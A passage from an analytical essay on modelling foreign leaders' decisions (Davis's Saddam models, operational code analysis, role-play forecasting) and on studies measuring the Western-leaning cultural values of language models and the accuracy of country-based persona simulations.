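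Davis modelled Saddam's judgement of the risks of invading Kuwait using four factors: how likely the United States was to defend Kuwait, how likely it was to send forces to Saudi Arabia, how bad that would be for Iraq, and how other Arabs would react. A table gave the level of risk for each combination. Suppose Saddam thinks that the Americans are unlikely to defend Kuwait, but that their arrival in Saudi Arabia would be very bad for Iraq. If he rates the chance of their arrival as low, he sees a low risk, regardless of how other Arabs react. If he rates it as marginal, he sees a high risk.

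The decision therefore depends heavily on what Saddam believed about American resolve. Davis broke that down into the resolve of President Bush, Congress and the allies, and the warnings Saddam had received. The warnings were diplomatic messages of varying firmness and a very small military exercise. In the algebra used earlier for the Cuban missiles, Saddam's belief about American resolve is *p*, the chance that the rival will tolerate the move. Kent's drafters filled in Khrushchev's *p* without testing it, but Davis's table has columns for it that a colleague can dispute.

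To combine such judgements, Davis's team turned the words into numbers and added them up, with weights that depended on the leader. The principle is easy to see with invented figures. Let outcomes run from −2 (very bad) to +2 (very good), and let

score = *a* × likely + *b* × best + *c* × worst.

An option might have a marginal likely outcome (0), a very good best case (+2) and a very bad worst case (−2). A risk-taker who gives these weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 scores the option at +0.8, while a cautious leader who swaps the last two weights scores it at −0.8. Following prospect theory in psychology, Davis also let the balance of risk and gain shift with the leader's circumstances, since people who find their present situation unbearable will accept more risk for the same gain. A persona prompt can also state weights, as one used to play Russia in a crisis game does, but the model may not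 apply them.

### Why Davis wants at least two models

Davis and Arquilla's *Thinking About Opponent Behavior in Crisis and Conflict* (1991) makes it a basic rule to develop at least two models of an opponent and keep using them until the decision is made. Governments tend to settle on a single best estimate, and officials who question it can damage their reputations. If the procedure requires a second model, officials can present one without being seen as dissenters.

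In July 1990, Davis and his colleagues ran a planning game for officials from several US agencies. The officials spent two hours repeating that Saddam would never invade Kuwait, and then had to work through what they would do if he threatened it. He invaded a few weeks later. Davis reports that one participant, a senior intelligence officer, was perhaps the first person in the crisis to conclude that Saddam would invade.

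The game prepared people for a possibility but did not predict it. Davis's accounts also differ on when the modelling began. The 2003 collection dates the first work on Saddam to before the invasion, while the 1997 paper says it started afterwards, so that Davis and Arquilla had no trouble building a model that explained the invasion. Both can be true if only a rough version existed in July. Better evidence comes from later, when, by Davis's account, the models correctly predicted that Saddam would not escape through a partial withdrawal from Kuwait, a move American strategists feared. This is one success, reported by the people who built the models, and Davis has published no tally of hits and misses.

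He also warns against picking whichever model currently looks better, since leaders change their minds as events unfold. The alternative is to choose a policy that works tolerably well whichever model is right. *Deterrence and Stability for the Korean Peninsula*, of which Davis is the principal author, gives an example from the 1970s. American planners could not tell whether future Soviet leaders would think about nuclear war as Americans did or as Soviet military doctrine suggested, so they designed their forces to deter the most warlike leaders they could imagine. Such a hedge is also risky, because a leader with defensive aims may feel threatened by forces built to deter an aggressive one.

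Two models also help only if one of them is close to the truth. By 2003 Saddam had halted his nuclear programme but kept this secret to influence the United States, Iran and rivals at home. Outsiders understood this only after the war. If analysts had used one model in which he was building a bomb and another in which he was openly complying, both would have been wrong.

Davis had less to work with on his later subjects. When he and a colleague modelled Kim Jong Il in the mid-1990s, soon after Kim came to power, officials found the result provocative but not persuasive enough. For al Qaeda, he doubted that Osama bin Laden's thinking was worth much time. He proposed separate models of lieutenants, foot soldiers, financiers and supportive heads of state, with competing versions of each. *Toward an Analytic Basis for Influence Strategy in Counterterrorism* (Davis, 2012) extended the approach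 to why people take part in terrorism.

### Operational code analysis

As Levy describes in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, the political scientist Alexander George also argued for models of particular adversaries instead of a general theory of how states behave. His best-known tool was the operational code, a set of beliefs about politics that an analyst reconstructs from a leader's own words. The idea came from Nathan Leites, who studied the writings of the Bolsheviks at RAND around 1950. In 1969 George reduced it to ten questions. Five are about how the leader sees the world, such as whether politics is basically a matter of conflict and how much control a person has over events. The other five are about how the leader thinks one should act, such as how to pursue a goal and handle risk.

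In the 1990s Stephen Walker, Mark Schafer and Michael Young worked out a way of answering these questions by counting verbs. For each relevant verb in a speech, a coder records whether the actor is the speaker's own side or someone else, and whether the action is cooperative or hostile. Two of the resulting scores are

view of others = (cooperative acts by others − hostile acts by others) ÷ all acts by others

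sense of control = acts by own side ÷ all acts.

Suppose a president's speech contains 40 such verbs. The president's own side is the actor in 10 of them. Of the 30 acts by others, 6 are cooperative and 24 are hostile. The view of others is then (6 − 24) ÷ 30 = −0.6, on a scale from −1 to +1, and the sense of control is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. The president describes others as mostly hostile and as taking most of the actions.

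Anyone with the same speech and coding rules can repeat the count. But the count measures what the leader says in public, often in a speechwriter's words and for a particular audience. A movement that has issued only three communiqués has produced too few verbs for a stable score. The scores also don't predict what a leader will do. A leader who feels surrounded and powerless might strike first or might wait, and the analyst still has to judge which.

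### Red teams

A red team is a group of people who plan and argue as the adversary would, like the mock Kremlin staff that Kent described. The 1986 report proposed using Ivans in place of red teams, partly because with a program every opposing team can face the same kind of Soviet behaviour. Davis later thought that human war games had consistently worked better than elaborate simulations, except for calculations such as logistics, because people can quickly draw on whatever knowledge a new situation requires.

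Red teams are of little use if nobody accepts their results. During the Vietnam War, according to Knowledge at Wharton, high-ranking American officers role-played the bombing of North Vietnam and found that not bombing would work better than either limited or full-scale bombing. The administration ignored their finding. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, describes a similar case at a New Zealand electricity company, whose executives role-played their competitors in a new market. The executives dismissed the exercise because the simulated companies behaved so differently from what they expected, but it turned out to be right. Both stories come from advocates of role-play, and exercises that misled people are less likely to be retold.

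### How accurate are these methods?

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong collected much better evidence on role-play. They took real conflicts, disguised most of them, and asked people to choose the actual decision from a short list. Some people read a description and relied on unaided judgement. Others took part in role-play, which Green calls simulated interaction. Each of them received one part, and Green also handed out name badges in the sessions he ran. The groups then met, negotiated for up to about an hour, and reported their decisions. Green also e-mailed the material to several hundred game theorists, specialists in the mathematics of strategic choice, 21 of whom sent forecasts.

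*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combined the results for eight conflicts. The role-thinking rows come from Green and Armstrong's study, in which people only imagined themselves as the parties.

| Method | Participants | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | 28% |
| Unaided judgement | Novices | 31% |
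| Game theorists' own approach | Game theorists | 31% |
| Role thinking | Students | 33% |
| Role thinking | Naval postgraduates | 31% |
| Interactive role-play | Groups of novices | 62% |

Only interaction between role-players clearly beat chance. Before hearing the results, 77 people with an interest in conflicts had expected game theorists to be right 50 per cent of the time and role-players 40 per cent. Taking the most common decision across several role-plays of the same conflict improved accuracy further, giving the right answer in seven of the eight conflicts.

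Green reports that Erev and colleagues, and also Goodwin, suspected that his original conflicts were of a kind that didn't suit game theorists. In response, he added three conflicts of types that game theorists had chosen to forecast. The game theorists' accuracy rose to 39 per cent on these, but role-players reached 63 per cent. Green concedes that eight conflicts is a small sample and that he cannot show it is representative. He also saw no sign that the game theorists had built formal models, so the study may have tested their expertise rather than game theory itself.

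The multiple-choice format may have helped everyone. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers listed the possible decisions after the conflict was over, and someone who knows the outcome may write a list or description that hints at it. An analyst facing a live crisis has no list that is certain to contain the actual decision. Armstrong defended the work in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* (2002), arguing that its biases, if anything, favoured game theory. But he was Green's collaborator and had supplied much of the original data, so his defence was not independent.

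A bigger problem here is that most of the conflicts were strikes, pay disputes and business deals in Western countries. Only one was between states. In 1975 Syria dammed the Euphrates, Iraq threatened to bomb the dam, and both massed troops before Syria agreed to release more water. Nine of ten role-playing groups predicted this outcome, but so did six of eight game theorists and about half of the people using unaided judgement. The students played countries with invented names, so they could not have drawn on knowledge of Iraqi or Syrian leaders. Apparently, the situation alone was enough to suggest the outcome. That is encouraging for anyone simulating a poorly documented government, but one case cannot show how often culture can be left out.

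Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, recommends players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent. Green's data hardly test this. In a role-play about an investment decision at a British steel company, he gave the leading parts in eight groups to students who considered themselves natural leaders or good with numbers. Five of those groups were right, as were five of the nine groups that were not cast this way. Choosing students for these traits is not much like finding someone who thinks like a member of a foreign politburo.

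### What the older methods cost and what they reveal

Davis estimated that the most valuable part of the Saddam work took days to weeks, plus months of tidying up, and needed a talented team from several disciplines. Role-play requires less expertise but more people. Green's groups had five or ten members and usually met for half an hour to an hour, so each forecast took roughly four to ten person-hours, and ten forecasts of the same conflict took 40 to 100. Preparation took additional time. For a dispute over one employee's pay grade, Green interviewed the three main participants and tested the material on 50 students.

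A persona prompt takes minutes to write, but it leaves out most of what Davis's team spent weeks writing down. Davis's tables show which options the leader considered, what he believed about American resolve, and how heavily he weighed the worst case. A Kuwait specialist who disagrees can change one cell and see whether the decision changes. Readers can also inspect the speeches and counting rules used in operational code analysis. Role-play is more opaque because readers can inspect the written materials but not the players' reasoning. It makes up for this with a record of decisions that others can score.

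With a persona prompt, the analyst sees only an instruction and an answer. If asked, the model will also list beliefs, rejected options and weights, but these are generated text too and may not be what produced the answer. An analyst could still save much of the labour by having a model draft Davis's tables for two rival versions of a leader. Specialists would then have to check each entry, and if little is known about the leader, they would have no evidence against which to check many of the entries.

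## Whose values do language models express by default?

If a language model drafts one of Davis's tables for a little-known leader, it will fill in some entries without evidence. Those entries will probably come from the model's defaults, the judgements it produces when nobody has told it whom to answer as. Researchers have measured these defaults by giving models questionnaires that people in many countries have already answered. On moral and social questions, most models answer more like people in rich Western countries than like people elsewhere. Psychologists call these Western populations WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic).

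### The text that models learn from

Much training text comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that publishes copies of billions of web pages. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that about half of that text is in English. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5 per cent of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0 per cent.

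Other counts differ widely. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* puts English at only 20 per cent of all web pages and Chinese at 19 per cent. Part of the gap probably comes from counting pages instead of sites, since a multilingual site has pages in several languages. But OBDILCI puts Chinese at under 3 per cent on the million most visited sites, so a developer who collects text mainly from prominent sites will miss most of the Chinese web.

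Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists 122 languages that each account for less than 0.1% of the pages in a 2026 crawl. The 1.7 billion figure is rough because Keenable has speaker numbers for only seven of these languages.

A page's language is also an imperfect guide to its region. According to Common Crawl, 42 per cent of addresses in a 2025 crawl ended in a country code such as .ru, but 55 per cent had a generic ending such as .com. An English page on a .com address may come from Lagos, Mumbai or Ohio, so nobody knows the crawl's regional make-up precisely. The crawl probably underrepresents people outside WEIRD societies. As Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) point out in *Which Humans?*, they are less likely to be literate, to use the internet, or to write anything that AI companies can easily collect.

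Developers then filter the crawl. Common Crawl lists several filtered versions made by others, including Google's C4, Hugging Face's FineWeb, and MADLAD-400, which covers more than 400 languages. A filter that keeps only English or favours polished prose will remove more text from some countries than from others. But the leading companies, including those that release their models' weights, do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much filtering has changed each country's share of the text.

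### The people and rules behind post-training

The people who decide which answers are better during post-training have often been crowdworkers, technology workers and university students from WEIRD populations, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026). *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, by Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), gives one of the more detailed accounts of a particular model. Most of that model's pretraining text was in English, and the people who gave feedback on its helpfulness were mainly North Americans, whose demographics roughly matched the US census.

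To make the model honest and harmless, Anthropic also used a constitution, a short list of written principles. *Living constitutions* (2026) traces the first published version to the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service, and rules that DeepMind wrote for its chatbot Sparrow. Under one principle, the model had to choose the response least likely to offend "a non-western audience". That may prevent some insults, but the model doesn't learn from it what such an audience thinks. The current constitution relies more on explained values than on short rules, and its main author is Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found one attempt to involve the public, which included only US citizens.

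It is hard to say how much of the skew comes from post-training. Durmus and colleagues compared versions of their model with different amounts of training on human feedback, and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. This suggests that pretraining had already produced much of the skew, although human feedback can change other properties, such as how much the answers vary.

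### The first measurements

Durmus and colleagues took 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international surveys, the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey (WVS). For each question, they compared the probability the model gave to each option with the share of people in a country who chose it. They scored the match as

similarity = 1 − Jensen–Shannon distance,

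where the distance is zero if the two sets of percentages are identical, and averaged the scores over all the questions. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries.

Even the country whose answers were most like the model's overall could differ widely from it on a particular question. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 per cent, while 41 per cent of Americans, 49 per cent of Turks and 83 per cent of Russians chose it.

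Atari and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT to each World Values Survey (WVS) question and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 nations for which other researchers had measured cultural distance from the United States, the match declined as that distance grew, with a correlation of −0.70. The match was also better in countries that were richer (0.85) and had more internet users (0.69). Since richer countries also tend to have more internet users, these correlations cannot show whether a lack of online text caused the poorer matches.

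The same team also tried tests that don't ask for opinions. In one, a respondent picks the two items that belong together from a set such as shampoo, hair and beard. People in WEIRD societies are more likely than people elsewhere to choose by category (hair and beard) rather than by relationship (hair and shampoo). GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

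### How to place a model on a cultural map

The best-known measurement uses a map of the world's values designed by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five GPT models on it beside 107 countries and territories. The method has five steps:

1. Take people's answers to ten survey questions on matters such as happiness, trust, God, abortion, homosexuality and national pride.
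2. Put the answers on a common scale by subtracting the average for each question and dividing by its standard deviation. If the average is 5 and the standard deviation 3, an answer of 8 becomes +1.
3. Use principal component analysis to find two weighted sums of the ten scores, PC1 and PC2, that capture as much of the variation between people as possible. PC1 runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and trust. PC2 runs from traditional to secular values.
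4. Rescale the sums to get map coordinates, x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01. A country's position is the average of its people's coordinates.
5. Ask the model the same ten questions and put its answers through the same arithmetic.

The straight-line distance between two points measures how different their values are. For example, a model at (3, 1) and a country at (0, −3) would be 5 units apart. But the two sums capture only 39 per cent of the variation in people's answers, so points close together on the map can still represent different answers to many questions.

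GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland, but 3.95 from Ghana, 4.00 from Libya and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models, which OpenAI released between 2020 and 2024, leaned towards self-expression. They varied more on the traditional–secular axis, with no trend over time. GPT-3, the oldest, leaned towards self-expression too, although according to Tao and colleagues, OpenAI introduced training on human feedback only with its successor. This is further evidence that the lean begins in pretraining.

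Tao and colleagues told the models, in ten slightly different wordings, to answer as "an average human being" rather than give their own views. The models' answers were close to Finland's on the cultural map, far from those of most people, so the models got even this undemanding persona wrong. "American" doesn't quite describe the result either. The United States is closer to the survival end of the map than Australia and the Nordic countries, as *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes, and GPT-4o's nearest neighbours were all European.

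### Newer models, including Chinese ones

The lean toward self-expression values persists in models newer than those in which researchers first found it. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated Tao and colleagues' procedure on 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two models left too many questions unanswered to be placed on the map. The other ten were all on the self-expression side, and their average was only 0.39 units from the position that Tao and colleagues had reported for GPT. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of the 12, had a self-expression score of 1.28, compared with 3.66 for GPT-4o. This could mean the skew is shrinking, but a single model is not enough to establish a trend.

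In a more thorough test of Chinese models, Haslett and colleagues gave ten Chinese and ten American models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Claude Opus 4, a questionnaire on moral values and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. They compared each model's pattern of high and low ratings with those of thousands of Chinese and American people. All the models resembled the Americans more. The lean toward American responses was only about a tenth smaller in the Chinese models on the World Values Survey questions, and no smaller on the moral questionnaire.

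A few subjects account for much of the difference. The models and the Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. They also gave higher ratings to statements about caring for others. Haslett and colleagues suggest that the models' answers may come from training them to be harmless, a standard aim of post-training in both countries. Chinese developers also use the same English-heavy web text, and OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained its models on the output of GPT models. The Chinese government requires models to reflect socialist values, but the requirement has evidently had little effect on these questions.

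The results are less consistent with a different questionnaire. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) compared eight models with six countries on 24 questions developed by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, many of them about work. Five models, including GPT-5 and two from DeepSeek, were closest to the United States, and the DeepSeek models were farthest from China. But Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were closest to Iran. GPT-4 was reasonably close to every country except the United States, whereas on Tao and colleagues' map it was near Australia and far from Jordan and Tunisia. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-4, but the choice of questions probably matters more, because a model can answer like Australians about abortion and quite differently about how to treat a boss.

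Some results contradict the general pattern. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that the combined scores of two Chinese models prompted in Chinese closely reflected Chinese values, although DeepSeek's scores alone did not. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) found that an American model grouped items by relationship more often than a Chinese model did, whereas East Asian people usually do this more often than Americans.

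A model's country of origin is a poor guide to its values. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) tested 20 models, several of them Russian, on 224 dilemmas with two defensible options each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second both for choosing secular options and for choosing options that favour personal autonomy, whatever role it had in the dilemma. GPT-5, also American, was always in the bottom quarter on autonomy. No people have answered these dilemmas, so the results show how models differ from one another but not which country they resemble.

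The skew now also appears in Chinese models, and it has not clearly shrunk. Nobody can reliably measure how much it has changed since 2023, because the studies use different questions, countries and measures of distance.

### Asking in another language

Translating the questions did not remove the skew in two studies, which suggests that it does not come mainly from English prompts. Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but the model's answers did not become most similar to those of people who speak these languages. When asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to American, Canadian and some European opinion than to Russian opinion. In Haslett and colleagues' study, asking in Chinese moved the models' answers only slightly towards those of Chinese participants.

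Political positions seem to depend more on language. *The World According to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ülgen, 2025) asked five models about ten disputed issues in international relations. Alibaba's Qwen replied in English that Russia's concerns about NATO enlargement were "not entirely valid" in principle, but in Chinese it called them "reasonable". ByteDance's Doubao followed the official Chinese line even in English, while Meta's Llama sometimes replied as if it represented the US government.

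Ülgen's comparison used only ten prompts, so it is suggestive at best. One plausible reason for the difference is that Chinese text about NATO repeats an official position, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to keep their models close to it. No comparable official text covers most questions about family or trust. An analyst who prompts in Chinese may therefore get Beijing's public position from a model whose other judgements have hardly changed.

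### Arabic models that lean West

Even language models trained only on Arabic defaulted to Western content when prompted in Arabic, according to Nguyen and Ahmad's summary of *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2024). In that study, Naous, Ryan, Ritter and Xu put Arab and Western names, foods and other items into the same sentences and compared how the models treated them.

*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) compared models' answers with survey answers from Egypt and the United States. One of the models, AceGPT, is a version of Llama 2 trained further on Arabic text. On the looser of two measures of agreement, the extra training lowered the score for the United States from 63 to 53 but raised the score for Egypt only from 46 to 48. On the stricter measure, AceGPT was slightly closer to Egypt.

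AceGPT was also one of the two models that Nguyen and Ahmad could not place on the map. It never answered the question about national pride and sometimes declined to answer others. Nguyen and Ahmad asked the questions only in English, which may have put an Arabic model at a disadvantage.

### Are the answers stable enough to mean anything?

Critics of these studies object that a model's survey answers change with the wording and format of the question, so they may not reveal any values at all. Nguyen and Ahmad tested this by calculating, for each model and question,

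noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across rewordings) ÷ spread between models.

In 42 per cent of cases, the noise was larger than the typical difference between models. Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, as far as some countries are from each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rating of homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings, though usually only slightly.

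This makes it unwise to rank models by their map positions, or to call one Finnish and another Dutch. It does much less to weaken the finding that the models lean the same way, because the ratio compares noise with the differences between models and ignores any lean they share. Suppose every model rates an action 8 or 9 out of 10, rewording shifts the ratings by a point, and a country's average is 2. The ratio will be high, but no rewording will bring any model close to the country's average. In Nguyen and Ahmad's data, the friendly and combative tones on average pushed the models further towards self-expression and secular values.

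Fixed answer options cause other errors. Didenko and colleagues review a study in which 43 models tended to pick whichever option was labelled A. They also describe one by Meyer and colleagues in which models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Such tendencies explained 81 to 90 per cent of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9 to 16 per cent in people's. Didenko and colleagues' own dilemmas are open to the same criticism because their options were in a fixed order, usually with the secular or pro-autonomy option second.

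These habits can't easily explain Haslett and colleagues' results. A model that simply tended to choose high numbers would rate both homosexuality and corporal punishment as justifiable, but the models rated them in opposite directions, as Americans do.

Survey answers may not predict what a model writes in other settings. Didenko and colleagues cite a comparison of questionnaire answers with free-text responses to situations, in which the typical correlation within a model was 0.04. *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* instead measures values in longer writing, by counting how often themes such as duty and personal ambition appear in texts by models and by people from four cultures. This method predicted models' behaviour on culture-related tasks better than existing methods did.

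The surveys' subject matter also limits their use to anyone simulating a foreign leader. Tao and colleagues' ten questions and the 19 that Haslett and colleagues took from the WVS cover topics such as religion, sexuality and trust, and none is about when a threat is worth the risk of war. Ülgen's prompts are closer to a leader's concerns, and not all the models leaned West on them.

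## Does naming a country make a model answer like its people?

Researchers have compared models' persona-prompted answers with surveys from dozens of countries. Naming the country usually moves a model's answers closer to the survey responses, but not close enough, and it does almost nothing to make the simulated individuals resemble real ones. A model's default values therefore still matter when it is given a persona.

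### American beginnings

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023), who coined the term silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many*, used data from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. They turned respondents' details into short backstories and had GPT-3 answer political questions as those people. The model's answers correlated with one another in much the same way as the real respondents' answers did. In their hardest test, they gave the model 11 of a person's answers and had it supply a twelfth. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that even then, the team compared overall patterns and explicitly did not check individuals one by one. The result is therefore evidence of fidelity for Americans as a group.

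Ku and colleagues cite work by Hewitt and others in which GPT-4 predicted how the changes tested in 70 survey experiments would affect Americans' responses. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.91. Models have probably learned from more text about Americans than about any other people, so these results are close to a best case.

### First tests abroad

Qu and Wang (2024), in *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation*, took the method to six countries. They used one World Values Survey question, on whether protecting the environment or economic growth should come first, and had GPT-3.5 answer it 100 times as each respondent. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

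κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If a model and its respondents would agree half the time by chance and actually agree 62 per cent of the time, kappa is 0.24. That is about what Qu and Wang found for the United States (0.239). For Japan kappa was 0.024 and for South Africa 0.006, so the model's choices carried almost no information about the respondents' own. The Japanese prompts were in Japanese, which rules out the use of English as the reason for the failure there.

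The study tested one old model on one question, so it is weak evidence about models in general. Much of the American figure may also reflect inference from closely related answers in the prompt rather than knowledge of Americans. On a two-option version of the question, kappa for Americans was zero when the prompt gave only demographic details. It rose to 0.270 when the prompt added five facts about each person's environmental views and activities, such as whether they had given money to an ecological organisation.

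*Beyond WEIRD* (2025) compared GPT-4's simulated respondents with real ones in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates on sustainability, financial literacy and women's employment. On average, the simulated answers were reasonably similar to the real ones in all three countries, but the correlations tended to be weaker in the two Gulf states. The simulated respondents were also more progressive and more financially literate than the real ones. This bias was smaller in the Gulf states than in the United States, so a stronger progressive bias can't explain the weaker correlations there.

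### Thirty European countries

Chuyao Wang (not Qu's co-author) ran a far larger test in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026). Wang used the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries, and two small open models, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Wang drew 685 respondents from each country and described each with 20 details, such as age, income and internet use. The models then answered 42 questions as each respondent, on subjects such as trust in the police, immigration and happiness.

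For each question, Wang calculated the correlation between the real and simulated averages for the 30 countries. A correlation of 1 means that the model puts the countries in the right order with the right relative spacing, and −1 means that it has them exactly backwards. By removing and adding details, Wang could see which ones affected the correlation. The table gives the median correlation across the 42 questions for Qwen in role-play, along with a baseline that uses no model.

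| What the prompt contained | Median correlation of country averages |
|---|---|
| Gender, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| Gender, age, birth year and country | 0.52 |
| Country alone | 0.52 |
| Full profile | 0.44 |
| Full profile without country or region | 0.34 |
| No model: average of neighbouring countries | 0.55 |

The country label alone did as well as any richer description. Adding political details to the short profile lowered the correlation, as did adding education, work and income. The drop from 0.52 to 0.44 is small but probably real, since two identical runs typically differed by 0.06 on a question.

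Simulations of individuals were much less accurate. Within a country, the median correlation between a respondent's real answer and the simulated one never exceeded 0.028. An ordinary regression on five of the personal details reached 0.21, so the details contain some information, but the model made almost no use of it. When Wang repeated a run, 95 per cent of the variation among simulated people in the same country was random. Prompting Qwen to forecast the described person's answer instead of role-playing that person made no difference. Forecasts had beaten role-play in the American test by Grief-Albert and colleagues, but there the models estimated percentages for a whole population rather than one person's reply.

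Two details of the study show how easily such tests can overstate a model's accuracy. If Wang had pooled the country averages for all 42 questions, the correlation would have been 0.82. But some questions use a scale from 0 to 10 and others from 1 to 4, so a program that answered near the middle of every scale would do well on that measure without distinguishing one country from another. Wang's first profiles also included details that overlapped with some of the questions. One of these questions asked how many people the respondent could discuss personal matters with. The simulated answers to it correlated 0.85 with the real ones, but only 0.04 after Wang removed the overlapping details.

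### The wrong label and the upside-down scale

To test whether the model was responding to the particular country named, Wang gave every respondent's profile a wrong one. A Finn's profile, for example, might begin with "I live in Portugal" and otherwise stay the same. On questions whose scales ran in the expected direction, the median correlation with the respondents' real countries was 0.56 with the true label, 0.40 with no label and 0.34 with a wrong one. The wrong label lowered the correlation more than removing the label did, which could happen only if the model was using the country named.

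However, when the prompt named the wrong country, such as Portugal for a Finnish respondent, the answers matched that country hardly better than they matched the real one. This seems to conflict with Wang's conclusion that the label works as a single assumption about a country, which details about the respondent don't revise. If the label worked only that way, the mislabelled answers should have matched the named countries about as well as correctly labelled answers match theirs. The rest of the profile evidently still pointed to the respondent's own country. A simple classifier could identify the country from a profile that omitted the country's name 29 per cent of the time, against 3 per cent by chance, mainly from the descriptions of education, marital status and work.

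The model also ranked countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions. The correlation was lowest, at −0.82, for whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On the survey's card, 1 means strong agreement and 5 means strong disagreement, but Wang's prompt gave only the range, "1-5". A model that associates the Netherlands with tolerance but takes 5 to mean strong agreement would give the Dutch a high number, which indicates intolerance on the survey's scale. If a model misread the scale this way, knowing more about European attitudes would make it reverse the ranking more completely.

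Wang tested this explanation on 22 questions by naming the two ends of each scale in words. The country label had made rankings worse on the reversed scales, but now it improved them on eight of the ten that Wang counted. The same happened with Llama. For Qwen with the full profile, the median correlation on the 22 questions was 0.65 with the ends named and 0.32 in a run with numbers alone. Correlations within countries also rose, from 0.01 to 0.08, but remained well below the regression's.

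A few words in the prompt thus changed the apparent result from ignorance of European opinion to a moderately good grasp of it. Wang suspects that some disagreements between published studies come from differences in how they present their answer scales rather than from what the models have learned.

The experiment cannot separate the model's knowledge of surveys from stereotype. Its rankings were best for trust in the police, parliament and the legal system, with correlations near 0.80, and outsiders write a great deal about these subjects. The model did badly on how safe people feel walking home after dark, which has no well-known international ranking, although that question was also one of those with a reversed scale. Wang compares the model to people who agree with one another about national character but whose ratings don't match the traits people in those nations report. For an analyst,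 the difference between survey knowledge and stereotype matters most when a country's reputation is out of date, because a model that relies on reputation will repeat it.

### Asking the neighbours

A model can rank countries correctly and still get their levels badly wrong. Qwen's averages were too high for all 30 countries, by 0.36 scale points in Finland up to 1.40 in Bulgaria, and they varied much less across countries than the real averages did.

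Wang compared the model's estimates with a method that needs no AI, which predicts a country's average by averaging the real averages of the other countries in its region. With every scale converted to run from 0 to 1, the median error was 0.056 for the regional method and 0.180 for the model. The regional method was closer on 41 of the 42 questions, and adding national income per head reduced its median error to 0.052. Its advantage in ranking countries was too small to mean much, and the model was at a disadvantage because its prompts left the scales unlabelled. But Wang reports that the regional method predicted the averages themselves more accurately than any version of the prompt did.

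Earlier survey answers can also predict people's responses better than a model can. *Matching-LLM* (2024) combined a model's answers with those that similar people had given in an earlier wave of the World Values Survey. In China, the combination beat the model alone every time on six questions held back for testing, but the earlier answers by themselves were closer still to what respondents said.

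These baselines work only where somebody has done surveys. North Korea's neighbours are China, Russia and South Korea, and averaging opinion in those three countries would not give a credible estimate of North Korean opinion. People are therefore most tempted to use a model where they have no simple estimate to compare it with and no survey to check it against. Wang would allow silicon sampling for exploratory rankings of countries, on topics where the method has already passed a test elsewhere and no surveys from comparable countries exist.

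The European results don't show how well naming a country works for places that are scarce in training data, because Europe is among the best-documented regions in the world. All the prompts were in English. They described party loyalty in general terms without naming any party, which may have hidden useful information about individuals. The models also had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

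### Sixty-four countries

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, covered a much wider range of countries. They took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey and had four models predict how satisfied each person was with life, on a scale from 0 to 10. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. The prompts named the country and gave dozens of other facts, including income, health, religion and how free the person felt.

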